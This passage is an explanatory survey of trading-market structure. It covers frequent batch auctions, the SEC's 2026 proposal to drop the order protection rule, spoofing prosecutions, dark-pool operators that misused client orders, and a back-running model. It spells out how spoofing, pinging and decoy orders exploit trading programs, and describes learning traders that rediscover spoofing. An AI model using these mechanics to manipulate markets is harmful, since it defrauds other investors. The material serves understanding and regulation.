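The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. They argued that trading firms race for speed because exchanges process orders one at a time. Even if ten equally fast firms respond to the same public news, one message has to come first, and its sender gets the whole profit. Every firm therefore has a reason to keep spending on speed.

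In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose an offer at $50.00 becomes stale because the stock is now worth $50.05. The seller has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, the ten firms must bid against each other, which pushes the auction price towards $50.05. Being 100 microseconds faster matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens 0.1% of the time.

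The delay between auctions also creates problems. A trader who buys an option and wants to sell shares against it can't be sure of the share price until the next auction. If other exchanges keep trading continuously, an exchange that runs auctions may have an out-of-date price for most of each interval, and traders may go elsewhere. An interval of a tenth of a second is also nearly 300 times as long as IEX's delay, so the auction exchange's quotes might not qualify for the order protection rule.

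Exchanges have little reason to switch from continuous trading to periodic auctions on their own, since they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite switch in March 2020, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Some venues have added random delays to incoming orders, which is a less drastic remedy.

Batch auctions would also do little to hide a parent order. If every exchange held its auction at the same moment, they would remove the gap between the first piece reaching exchange A and the last reaching exchange D. But a fund that needs 300,000 shares would still have to buy in one auction after another, and other traders could watch the results.

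### The proposal to repeal the order protection rule

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the agency received about 1,200 comments and that its head of trading, Jamie Selway, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

The SEC argues that the rule forces brokers to connect to every exchange, however small. Ten of the 17 stock exchanges each handle less than 1% of trading by value. Connecting to all 17 costs a broker about $5.7 million a year, and the SEC thinks dropping one would save about $307,000. Citadel Securities wants to keep the rule and says repealing it could give investors worse prices. The SEC accepts that some orders could get worse prices but doesn't expect much change on average for private investors.

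Repeal would give a large fund more ways to avoid being predictable. In the four-exchange example, it might buy all 10,000 shares from one seller at $50.013. That is more than the displayed $50.01 but less than the $50.015 average the fund ended up paying. But the sellers at $50.01 would be left with their shares, and if this happened often, they would have less reason to display good prices.

Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* notes that brokers would still have to seek the best result for their clients after the repeal, so most orders would probably follow much the same route as before. The proposal does not cover options. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) explains that a separate plan protects the best options prices, including those on IEX's new options market.

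## Spoofing and other ways to make an algorithm react, 2007–2026

A trader who knows what makes a program buy, sell or change its prices can trigger that response and profit from it, whereas a trader who only predicts a fund's next order has to wait for the fund to send it. Some traders have done this with small real trades, and others have baited trading bots on blockchains in a similar way. Spoofers do it with orders that they plan to cancel.

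### Two day traders and a pricing robot

Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the US firm Interactive Brokers, used a program to quote prices for thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. In late 2007, two day traders who did not know each other noticed the same flaw in it. The program raised its bid and ask after every purchase and lowered them after every sale, however few shares had traded. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it, according to Information Age.

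Suppose the program bids 49.80 kroner and asks 50.20, and moves both prices by 0.20 after each trade.

| Trader's action | Shares | Price | Program's new bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 2,000 | 50.20 | 50.00 and 50.40 |
| Makes five small purchases | 10 each | 50.40, rising to 51.20 | 51.00 and 51.40 |
| Sells | 1,000 | 51.00 | 50.80 and 51.20 |
| Sells | 1,000 | 50.80 | 50.60 and 51.00 |
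| Sells | 50 | 50.60 | 50.40 and 50.80 |

The trader makes 1,400 kroner on the 2,000 shares and loses 10 kroner on the 50 shares that moved the price. If the program had adjusted its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, those 50 shares would have raised its bid by only 0.005 kroner.

The two men also ran the pattern in reverse, selling first and buying back lower. Prosecutors charged them with 72 episodes, which earned an average of about 5,500 kroner each before commissions. They had to choose shares that few others were trading and finish within minutes, because someone else's order could spoil the pattern. The exchange's surveillance system repeatedly raised alarms, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange paused trading in one of the shares.

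An Oslo court convicted both men in October 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner. *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an investigator at the exchange, quotes the court's finding that the small trades were meant only to make the program react. An appeals court acquitted the men a year later. Prosecutors appealed to Norway's Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal by three votes to two (Norges Høyesterett, 2012).

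All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because they gave a false signal of demand for shares and produced artificial prices. But the majority thought the wording also covered conduct that nobody meant to punish, such as an investor placing only small orders to conceal how much it wants to buy. The majority therefore applied an unwritten exception, which depended mainly on how the market viewed the conduct and how much harm it could do.

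Expert witnesses said that market participants generally accepted this kind of trading. The two men had given no false information and traded small amounts. They had usually bought less than the program was offering, so other traders had little reason to think the price was too low. The majority added that a firm might sensibly choose a simple program and accept occasional losses to people who worked it out, and was reluctant to use criminal law to restrict how other investors adapted to it. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, reached this conclusion "with doubt".

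Judge Tønder, in dissent, argued that the men had created artificial prices solely to profit from them. A human market maker would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program continued for months. Tønder thought the men should have reported the flaw to the regulator. In the presentation *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor asked whether people were now free to manipulate a market when their counterparty was a robot (Knudsen, 2012). The ruling does not go that far, since it relied on the small sums and limited harm in this case.

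### Why false orders can move prices

Larsen and Veiby had to buy shares to move the price. A spoofer tries to move it with orders that never trade, by exploiting programs that use the order book to forecast prices. If the book holds orders to buy 1,000 shares and orders to sell 1,000, buy orders make up half the total. An extra order to sell 2,000 reduces that to a quarter. A program that expects the price to fall when sell orders dominate may then sell, or lower the price it is willing to pay.

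Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, use a small example to show when spoofing saves a trader money. A trader wants two shares, and sellers are offering one at $10 and another at $11, so buying both now costs $21. The price is equally likely to rise or fall by $1, so waiting also costs $21 on average. If a false sell order cuts the chance of a rise to 40%, the average cost of waiting drops to $20.60. But someone may buy from the false order, and replacing that share costs the trader an extra dollar on average. Spoofing therefore saves money if the chance of such a purchase is below 40%.

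Tao and colleagues conclude that spoofing is most attractive when other traders respond strongly to the balance of orders and the real balance is close to even. Placing the false order some distance from the best price also helps, because it is less likely to trade there.

### Michael Coscia's program

In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia automated this tactic. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, describes one cycle in copper futures, with prices in cents per pound.

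| Stage | Small order Coscia wanted filled | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 327.55 | Buy at 327.40, then 327.45, then 327.50 |
| Buying back | Buy 5 contracts at 327.50 | Sell 184 contracts in all, at 327.70, then 327.65 |

The large buy orders suggested rising demand, and someone bought Coscia's five contracts. The large sell orders then suggested plentiful supply, and someone sold five contracts back to him for less. The program cancelled the large orders, and the cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The profit was $62.50 on five contracts of 25,000 pounds of copper each. Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks by repeating such cycles tens of thousands of times.

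Coscia's programmer testified that the large orders were supposed to act "like a decoy". The program cancelled them after a set number of milliseconds, when one of them partly filled, or when the small order filled. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

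The witnesses who described losses worked for sophisticated trading firms. One said that Citadel had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another that XTX Markets had probably lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The firms' speed did not protect them, because a fast program reacts to false orders as quickly as to real ones.

A jury convicted Coscia in 2015 under a 2010 US law that bans placing orders "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so prosecutors could not use the law to distinguish him from other traders. The court replied that the law depends on what a trader intends when placing the order. Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading, unlike a market maker who is willing to trade when placing an offer but cancels it because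 the price has changed.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures on his own from London. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), filed by the CFTC, the US futures regulator, quotes 2009 emails in which he asked for a "cancel if close" function in his trading software. The resulting program placed four to six large sell orders, usually at least three price steps above the best offer. It moved the orders whenever the price moved, so other traders could see them but rarely trade against them.

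On May 4, 2010, for example, the program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, together worth more than $140 million. It changed each order's price 152 times in 12 minutes and then cancelled them all without a trade. Sarao typically sold contracts while the program was on and bought them back at a lower price. After switching it off, he typically bought more and sold them as the price recovered. His trading on May 4 made $876,823.

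Two days later, in the flash crash, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and soon mostly recovered. Sarao's layered orders had made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book for more than two hours before the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he later admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance in the order book. He agreed to pay $38.6 million and accept a permanent trading ban, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

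His part in causing the crash is less clear. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reconstructed the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances far from the best price had little or no relationship with later price moves. It attributes the crash to an already nervous market and the fund company Waddell & Reed's sale of 75,000 contracts, about 21 times Sarao's 3,600 layered contracts. According to the regulators' joint report in 2010, the fund used a percentage-of-volume program with a 9% target and no price limit, so it sold faster as other traders traded more.

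Sarao's program also cancelled its layered orders a minute or two before the steepest fall. It may still have contributed, since the imbalance might already have driven some buyers away, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot disprove this. The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott, made the fairly modest claim that the program "contributed to" the imbalances and market conditions before the crash, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Sarao's admission adds little evidence, because he made it as part of a settlement.

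But if distant orders barely affected prices, it is hard to see how the layering program helped Sarao make money. Some of his gains may have come from ordinary trading, or from false orders he placed closer to the market. On March 3, 2014, he twice bid for 2,000 contracts one price step below his own offer to sell 169. He sold all 169 within five seconds and cancelled both bids.

### JPMorgan and the law in 2026

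Traders at JPMorgan spoofed for years, many of them by hand. The CFTC (2020) found that they placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million for victims and $172.0 million in surrendered gains. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020) reported in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case* that 15 traders were involved and that the sanction was the largest ever for spoofing.

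The traders often used iceberg orders to hide the size of the trades they wanted, but showed the false orders in full. Christopher Jordan, one of the traders, told the FBI that he had spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms". The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025) gives figures for two of Jordan's colleagues that resemble Coscia's, although theirs are percentages of contracts and his are percentages of orders.

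| Trader | Genuine orders filled | False orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Gregg Smith, JPMorgan | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Michael Nowak, JPMorgan | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Smith, Nowak and Jordan appealed their convictions. They argued that spoofing was like bluffing in a negotiation, since everyone who traded with them received the contracts they had paid for. In August 2025, the court rejected this argument and held, as it had in three earlier cases, that spoofing is fraud because false orders deceive the market about supply and demand. Prosecutors can therefore also use the older fraud laws, as they did against Jordan.

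The CFTC's separate civil case against Nowak and Smith ended that December. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reports that Smith must pay $200,000. US law on spoofing was fairly settled by 2026. To prove spoofing, prosecutors must show that the trader intended to cancel the orders, but they needn't show that the price moved. Coscia's and Sarao's instructions to their programmers helped show their intent, but there might be no such instructions if a program learned to spoof by itself.

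### Programs that rediscover spoofing

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an optimisation program could find such tactics. The researchers first trained models to predict whether the prices of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

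The models' input was an average of the prices in the order book, weighted by the number of shares at each price. If buyers bid $9.99 for 1,000 shares and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.01, the average is $10.00. A new order to sell 2,000 at $10.05 raises the average to $10.025, even though nobody has traded. An attacker can therefore change the models' input without changing the market price.

Goldblum and colleagues had the optimisation program search for orders that would make the forecasts wrong, with limits on the size of the attack. It found strategies that human spoofers already used, without being programmed to copy them. This shows that a program can find spoofing tactics by searching for a model's weaknesses. The experiment can't establish whether the attacks would make money, because it used historical data, in which other traders could not respond.

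Tao and colleagues also describe a study by Miranda and others of a trader that learns to grow its investments as fast as possible. The trader always used spoofing or pinging orders unless fines or extra trading costs made them unattractive. A program with that goal would need a penalty or an explicit rule to stop it from spoofing.

Other traders can learn too, and false orders would achieve nothing if nobody trusted the order book. Suppose a genuine imbalance predicts the next price move correctly 60% of the time, and a trader who follows it gains one price step when the prediction is right and loses one when it is wrong. If a false imbalance always loses the trader one step, following the order book is profitable as long as fewer than one imbalance in six is false. Spoofing can persist below that level because traders still gain on average by using the order book.

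Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman found a similar result in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), which simulated traders who could either learn from the order book or ignore it. Adding a spoofer led fewer traders to use the book and generally reduced the total gains from trade. But in most versions of the simulation some traders kept using the book, so the spoofer could still mislead them. Tao and colleagues suggest that the false orders of competing spoofers could cancel out, which might reduce the problem.

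### What it costs to ignore false signals

A program can ignore orders until they have been in the market for a certain time. With a one-second rule, it would have ignored more than 99% of Coscia's large orders, but also 35% of those from other high-frequency traders. It would also have responded to genuine orders a second late. The rule would not have stopped Sarao, whose orders on May 4 stayed at each price for an average of nearly five seconds.

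A program that ignored orders far from the best price would have disregarded most of Sarao's layered orders. The results of Aldrich and colleagues suggest that it would have lost little useful information in E-mini futures, where such orders barely predicted prices. Studies cited by Tao and colleagues found that these orders improve forecasts in some other markets, so a program that ignores them there loses useful information.

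An algorithm that relies on completed trades is more expensive to deceive, because the deceiver has to put money at risk. But trades reveal demand later than orders do, and a program can still misread them. Timber Hill's program responded to real trades and lost money because it reacted to a trade of 10 shares as it would to one of 2,000.

Exchanges can also discourage spoofing by changing what they publish. Until the end of 2001, the Korean exchange showed the total number of shares in all buy and sell orders, which traders could inflate with orders far from the market price. To discourage this, it then stopped showing the totals to anyone, including honest traders, and showed the orders at the ten best prices on each side instead of the best five.

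Investigators can look for spoofing without changing the public data. Tao and colleagues propose comparing the order book just before and after each trade. If a large sell order disappears as soon as someone buys, the buyer may have placed it to lower the price. But market makers also cancel offers after a trade, so investigators need to know whether the same person bought the shares and cancelled the order. Spoofers can make that harder to establish by using several brokers and exchanges.

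A system for detecting spoofing helps only if someone acts on its warnings. The CFTC found that JPMorgan failed to investigate properly and stop the spoofing despite receiving internal surveillance alerts, inquiries from the exchange operator and the CFTC, and allegations from one of the bank's own traders.

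## Dark pools and the operators that exposed their clients' orders, 2004–2026

Fast traders can react to a fund's order on an exchange because the exchange shows it to them. A fund can avoid this by using a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display orders before they trade. The US broker ITG had run one called POSIT since 1987, and many more opened from the mid-2000s. The companies that ran these pools could still see the orders, and several used or shared that information.

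### How a midpoint match works

Most dark pools take their prices from the exchanges. Suppose the best public bid for a stock is $50.00 and the best offer is $50.02. One fund has an order in the pool to buy 20,000 shares at the midpoint, and another sends an order to sell 8,000. The pool matches them at $50.01, which is a cent per share better for each fund than trading at the public quote. The buyer's other 12,000 shares stay in the pool, where outsiders can't see them.

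The pool reports the trade afterwards, so everyone learns that 8,000 shares changed hands, but a midpoint price doesn't show whether a large buyer or a large seller is trading. The trader on the other side can tell, because it knows whether it bought or sold. Brugler and Comerton-Forde (2025) therefore argue in *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* that a fund's safety in a dark pool depends on whom it trades with.

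The fund may also wait for a match that never comes, and the price may move against it in the meantime. Cacciatore (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reports an industry estimate that 80% to 95% of the orders institutions send to US dark pools do not trade.

### Finding a hidden order with small trades

Traders can ping a dark pool for hidden orders, as they do on an exchange. With the same quotes, a trader sends the pool five orders to sell 100 shares each at the midpoint, and all five trade at $50.01. Buying the 500 shares back on an exchange at $50.02 costs the trader $5, but the trader now knows that someone in the pool is buying and may want many more shares.

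The trader might then buy 5,000 shares on exchanges at an average of $50.03. If this raises the public quotes to $50.05 and $50.07, the trader can sell the shares to the fund at the new midpoint of $50.06 and make $150. The fund pays $250 more than it would have at $50.01. But if the fund has already finished buying, or has set a limit of $50.03, the trader is left with 5,000 shares to sell elsewhere.

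A minimum order size makes this kind of test expensive. Pipeline, a New York dark pool that opened in September 2004, set minimums of 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock. With a 25,000-share minimum, a test in a $50 stock is a $1.25 million trade. Reversing it at a loss of one cent a share costs $250, and the price may move in the meantime. The trader must also sell the fund 25,000 shares to run the test.

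### Operators that traded against their clients

Pipeline showed its clients an orange light beside a stock's symbol when someone had a large order in it. The light didn't reveal the order's size, price or direction. Pipeline called the system "predator-proof" and said it had no trading desk gaming its clients' orders.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011) found that a subsidiary Pipeline owned and funded had taken part in about 80% of the pool's trading up to the end of 2009. When the light signalling a client's order came on, the subsidiary tried to work out whether the client was buying or selling, partly by sending test orders to Pipeline and other pools. If it thought the client was buying, it bought shares elsewhere and then tried to sell them to the client.

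Pipeline made this easier by giving the subsidiary a data feed that recorded exactly when each light went on and off. It refused the same feed to at least one market maker for fear that the firm would game the pool. To make the lights harder to interpret, Pipeline left each one on for a random time after an order ended, but it told only the subsidiary the range of possible delays. It also set the minimum order size below its advertised standard in many stocks, partly to reduce the subsidiary's risk.

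Pipeline paid the subsidiary's traders a bonus that was meant to protect clients. The bonus depended on how the price a client received compared with the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after it. Suppose a client places a buy order when the price is $50.00. The subsidiary's purchases raise the price to $50.20 within five minutes, and fifteen minutes later it fills the client's order at that price. If the price has stayed at $50.20, the trade looks fair by this measure, although the client has paid 20 cents a share more than the market price when it placed the order.

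Relative to that starting point, clients got worse prices when they traded with the subsidiary than when they traded with each other, though the SEC noted that other factors may have caused much of the difference. The subsidiary lost $19.7 million trading up to 2006 and made $32.2 million from 2008 to 2010, but its running costs exceeded its trading gains over its lifetime. Pipeline had created it mainly to give early clients someone to trade with.

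Pipeline paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Most of its clients then said they were uncomfortable with the subsidiary, according to Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011). Pipeline barred the subsidiary from the pool, decided to sell it, and apologised to other clients who had been happy to trade with it.

A secret trading desk at ITG could read clients' orders directly, whereas Pipeline's subsidiary usually had to guess what clients were doing. ITG described itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning it traded only for clients. The SEC (2015) found that between April and December 2010 the desk, known internally as Project Omega, received a live feed of orders that brokers had sent to ITG's algorithms. The feed showed the client, the stock, the direction, the full size of the parent order, how much had already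 traded and the algorithm in use. The desk's staff had helped build those algorithms, so they also knew where the child orders would go.

The desk had two main strategies. The SEC illustrates both with a stock quoted at $10.00 to buy and $10.02 to sell.

| What the desk saw | Where it bought | Where it sold | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker's buy order that an ITG algorithm was handling | On an exchange, at $10.00 | In POSIT, to the same broker, at $10.02 | 2 cents |
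| A client's sale at the midpoint in another dark pool, which suggested a buyer there | On an exchange, at $10.00 | In that pool, at $10.01 | 1 cent |

The first strategy worked only if the broker's order was set to pay the full offer price instead of waiting for the midpoint, so the desk had colleagues check its chosen clients' orders for this setting. ITG's compliance department had barred the desk in writing from seeing client orders, but the executive in charge of the desk also managed POSIT and the algorithms. He misled the department about how the desk traded until December.

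ITG admitted the facts and paid $20.3 million, about ten times the desk's revenue of $2.1 million. The desk traded 1.3 billion shares and took in only about 0.16 cents a share. It was an experiment limited to $500,000 of positions at a time, and a larger desk with the same feed could have done much more damage.

### Features that only some clients knew about

By 2014, UBS ran the largest US dark pool. The SEC (2015) found that in 2010 and 2011 UBS had offered an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, mostly to market makers and high-frequency traders. It let them price orders in fractions of a cent, which US rules forbid for most stocks. If a fund was waiting to buy at $50.00, a fast trader could bid $50.002 and buy the next 100 shares ahead of the fund for an extra 20 cents. About eight of UBS's roughly 35 existing clients were never told that the order type existed.

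UBS kept another feature secret. It let orders from UBS's own algorithms avoid fast traders, but other clients could not use it, and many did not know about it. When one employee suggested telling a fast firm that UBS had restricted its access, a colleague replied that clients "do not need to understand how and when our algos trade against them". UBS had also given 103 employees who did not run the pool, mostly technical staff, live access to its orders. UBS paid $14.5 million.

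ITG exposed POSIT's clients again by sharing summaries of their orders. According to the SEC (2018), ITG sent about ten high-frequency trading firms two lists every morning from late 2010 to mid-2015. One listed the 100 stocks in which POSIT had received the most immediate-or-cancel orders the day before, and the other the 100 in which such orders had traded most. Fast traders in the pool did not use this type of order, so the first list showed which stocks other clients wanted to trade. An ITG salesman advised firms to look for stocks that ranked high on the first list but not on the second, because someone probably still had shares to trade.

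The lists didn't name clients or show whether they were buying or selling, but fast traders could use them to work out where to look. The list of completed trades included those of clients who had asked ITG not to advertise them. ITG paid a further $12 million.

### Barclays and Credit Suisse on fast traders

By 2010, institutional clients were asking how dark pools would protect them from high-frequency traders. Barclays and Credit Suisse both offered to score the traders in their pools and let clients avoid the worst ones.

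Barclays sorted traders into six groups, from 0 for the most aggressive to 5 for the least. According to the SEC's findings, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016), Barclays sometimes moved aggressive traders, including its own market-making desk, into groups 4 and 5 by hand. Clients who had blocked groups 0 and 1 then unknowingly traded with these reclassified traders. Most of the manual changes moved traders into more aggressive groups, but Barclays did not adequately disclose the practice.

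Barclays also said that it checked for predatory trading every week, but it generally did not. It removed the largest aggressive participant from a marketing chart that was supposed to show the pool's 100 largest participants. After *Flash Boys* appeared in 2014, Barclays told clients that it deterred latency arbitrage by using fast data feeds direct from the exchanges, but it had no direct feed from the New York Stock Exchange and relied partly on slower consolidated data. A pool with slow data can match orders at an out-of-date midpoint, the problem IEX's coil was designed to prevent.

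Credit Suisse told clients that its scores were objective and updated monthly. The SEC (2016) found that staff used their own judgement throughout, and sometimes kept high-frequency firms out of the worst category even when their scores put them there. The bank also said that its order router did not favour any venue, although the router often followed a preset list and sent orders first to the bank's own pool, Crossfinder.

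A separate system called Crosslink gave two high-frequency trading firms details of client orders before the firms had committed any money. When the router had a child order to place, it could send one of them the stock, size and price, and that firm could then trade or decline. Crosslink handled 8.2 billion shares between 2009 and 2012, and Credit Suisse did not tell clients that the system used their orders.

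Both banks settled in January 2016. Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million, split equally between the SEC and the New York attorney general. Credit Suisse neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings and paid $84.3 million, which included a penalty for a second pool and $24.3 million in surrendered gains and interest.

### Why clients could not check

On an exchange, anyone with the data feed can see the displayed orders and check much of what happens to them. An institution that uses a dark pool to hide its orders from the market sees only its own trades there, so it has to rely more on what the operator tells it about who else is in the pool and how orders are handled.

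That company also had reasons to let high-frequency traders in. Clients leave a pool with few orders because they get few matches. High-frequency traders can supply more orders, and the operator earns commission on their trades. Pipeline got most of its volume from a high-frequency trader that it owned, although its chairman, Alfred Berkeley, complained in 2009 that "almost everyone else is addicted to the volume that comes from high-frequency trading".

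The cases are better evidence of deception than of how much money clients lost. The SEC had to show that the operators had misled clients or broken rules, and it generally did not estimate how their conduct affected the cost of a parent order.

### Disclosure, client scores and conditional orders

Until 2019, US pools described their operations to the SEC on a confidential form, so clients had to rely on marketing and on answers to their questions. Pools that trade listed shares now have to publish a longer form, ATS-N, which covers order types, who may use the pool, how the operator groups clients, and whether the operator or its affiliates trade there. This rule would have required UBS to disclose both of its secret features to everyone. A false description can still mislead clients, as it did at Barclays, but rivals and former employees can now read it and object. The form also covers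 a pool's rules but not its results, and Cacciatore notes that regulators are considering whether to require more data, including how often orders trade.

Many pools still score their clients, typically based on the price shortly after each trade. If a trader buys at $50.01 and the midpoint is usually $50.03 a second later, the sellers would have done better to wait, so the pool may let them avoid that trader. Cacciatore estimates that pools with elaborate versions of this scoring handle about 42% of US dark-pool volume. But a pension fund making a large purchase may also score badly, because its own buying raises the price.

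Many pools also accept conditional orders, which express interest without committing the client to trade. When the pool finds a match, it asks both sides to confirm. A fund can therefore post the same order for 100,000 shares in five pools without the risk of buying 500,000. However, the request to confirm reveals that someone wants to trade, so a prober can wait for a request and then decline, learning about the fund's order without trading. Pools can discourage this by tracking how often each client confirms and excluding those who rarely do.

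Minimum sizes remain common, but clients now often choose them. A fund that refuses any match below 5,000 shares is safe from 100-share test orders, but it also misses every genuine seller with fewer than 5,000 shares to sell.

### Evidence on pools that keep fast traders out

US pools can generally choose whom to admit as long as they handle less than 5% of a stock's trading. Brokers in the European Union lost that power in 2018, when the EU banned the private networks in which they had matched clients' orders. Brugler and Comerton-Forde point out that regulators made these decisions without evidence on whether restricting access helps investors.

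The study covered all dark trades in about 500 large Australian stocks from January 2017 to September 2019. Australia's two exchanges run dark pools that must admit everyone, while 13 brokers ran pools that could restrict access. Four of the brokers' pools banned high-frequency traders and similar firms, and the other nine generally let clients avoid trading with them.

About 92% of the trades took place at the midpoint, so the researchers could not tell whether the buyer or the seller had started them. Instead, they measured how far the public midpoint moved in either direction after each trade. If the other trader had learned something and acted on it, the midpoint should move more. After 60 seconds, the midpoint had moved about one basis point less following trades in the brokers' pools than following similar trades in the exchanges' pools, compared with an average move of about six basis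 points. After 30 minutes, there was no significant difference.

The brokers' clients might have had orders that moved prices less whichever pool they used. To test this, Brugler and Comerton-Forde used the closure of three brokers' pools, which forced those brokers to send their dark orders to the exchanges' pools. They attribute the closures to concerns about regulation and compliance rather than to poor results. They matched the three brokers' trades with similar ones at brokers whose pools stayed open, and again found less leakage in the brokers' pools. This is stronger evidence, though it still compares clients of different brokers.

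Two further results suggest that access was the reason. Trades leaked more information in pools that let clients opt out of trading with fast traders than in pools that banned those traders. Trades in the exchanges' pools were also followed by more one-sided trading on the public market, as one would expect if fast traders were acting on what they had learned.

The study could not measure the cost of whole parent orders. A one-basis-point difference in price movement does not necessarily mean a one-basis-point saving, because some of the moves may favour the fund. The data also leave out orders that never traded, and a pool that excludes fast traders has fewer potential matches. A fund in a hurry may reasonably prefer a pool that leaks more information if it can finish trading sooner there.

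### The effect on public prices

Off-exchange trading accounted for 50.2% of US share volume in the first half of 2025, according to Cacciatore, and it was still about half in the third quarter of 2026, judging by IEX's market-share figures. Most of it is private investors' orders that brokers send to large trading firms. The 33 registered dark pools and similar venues handled 44.3 billion shares a month, or about 12.8% of all volume.

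Critics object that dark pools rely on public prices while drawing away the orders that help set them. If uninformed investors move to dark pools, market makers quote wider spreads to those who stay on the exchanges. Similarly, in Kyle's model, when some uninformed traders announce their orders, dealers charge the others more. Wider public spreads can also hurt investors in the pools, since the midpoint is only as reliable as the quotes around it. Brugler and Comerton-Forde cite two studies, from 2017 and 2018, which found that separating orders in this way reduced liquidity on public markets.

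The effect on how quickly prices reflect new information is less clear. Informed traders often all want to buy, or all want to sell, the same stock at the same time, so many of them can't find a match in a dark pool and have to trade on an exchange, where their orders still move the price.

Australia requires small dark trades to improve on the best public price. This stops a pool from taking a trade away from someone who has publicly offered the same price. But a midpoint match automatically meets the requirement, so the rule does little to bring midpoint orders back to the exchanges.

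## Evidence on whether order anticipation harms investors or speeds price discovery, 2013–2026

The Australian dark-pool study could not show whether fast traders raised the cost of a fund's whole order. To find out, researchers need to know which trades belong to one large order and which traders are fast firms. Few have had such data, and most of it dates from before 2014.

Critics of order anticipation worry mainly that it discourages research. A fund spends money to learn that a company is worth more than its share price, and recovers the cost by buying before the price rises. A rival that infers this from the fund's orders can buy alongside it and take part of the profit without paying for any research. If research is less profitable, investors will do less of it, and share prices will become a poorer guide to which companies deserve more capital.

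Defenders of order anticipation reply that a market maker that spots an informed order early loses less to it, and so needs to recover less from other traders through the spread. They also argue that the price reaches its proper level sooner, which is fairer to anyone who sells in the meantime. The investor Warren Buffett has partly agreed with both sides. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) quotes his view that fast trading made "big orders" more costly but that small investors had "never had it so good".

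### A model of back-running

Yang and Zhu extended Kyle's model to two rounds of trading, such as the two halves of a day. Before the first round, an investor learns what a stock is worth and places an order. As in Kyle's model, the dealer sets a price after seeing only the total of this order and those from uninformed traders. A rival with no information of its own then observes the investor's order, with some error. In the second round, the investor, the rival and the uninformed traders all place orders, and the dealer sets a new price.

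The investor's first order *x* and the rival's observation *s* are

$$x = \beta(v - p_0) + z, \qquad s = x + \varepsilon$$

*v* is the stock's value, *p₀* is its starting price, and *β* is how strongly the investor responds to the difference between the two. *ε* is the rival's error, and *z* is a random amount the investor can add as a disguise.

Without *z*, a rival that observes the investor's first order accurately can infer the stock's value. If the investor always buys 1,000 shares for each cent of underpricing, a rival that sees an order for 30,000 knows the stock is worth 30 cents more and competes for the remaining profit in the second round. The investor may do better to vary the size at random, for example by buying 22,000 or 41,000 shares instead. The first order is then often the wrong size for what the investor knows, but the rival can no longer infer the value from it.

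The investor benefits from adding noise to its order only if its rivals can estimate the order accurately enough or there are enough of them. If the amount of uninformed trading is the same in both rounds, Yang and Zhu's formulas imply that an investor facing one rival adds noise only when the rival's typical error in estimating the order is below about 18% of the typical net uninformed order. With ten rivals, the threshold is about 120%, so the investor adds noise even if each rival has only a rough estimate of the order.

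The table shows the results of the same formulas when rivals observe the first order perfectly. Profits and losses are relative to the investor's profit without rivals, and the last two rows measure uncertainty by variance.

| | No rival | One rival | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's profit | 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Rivals' combined profit | – | 21 | 6 |
| Uninformed traders' loss | 100 | 95 | 84 |
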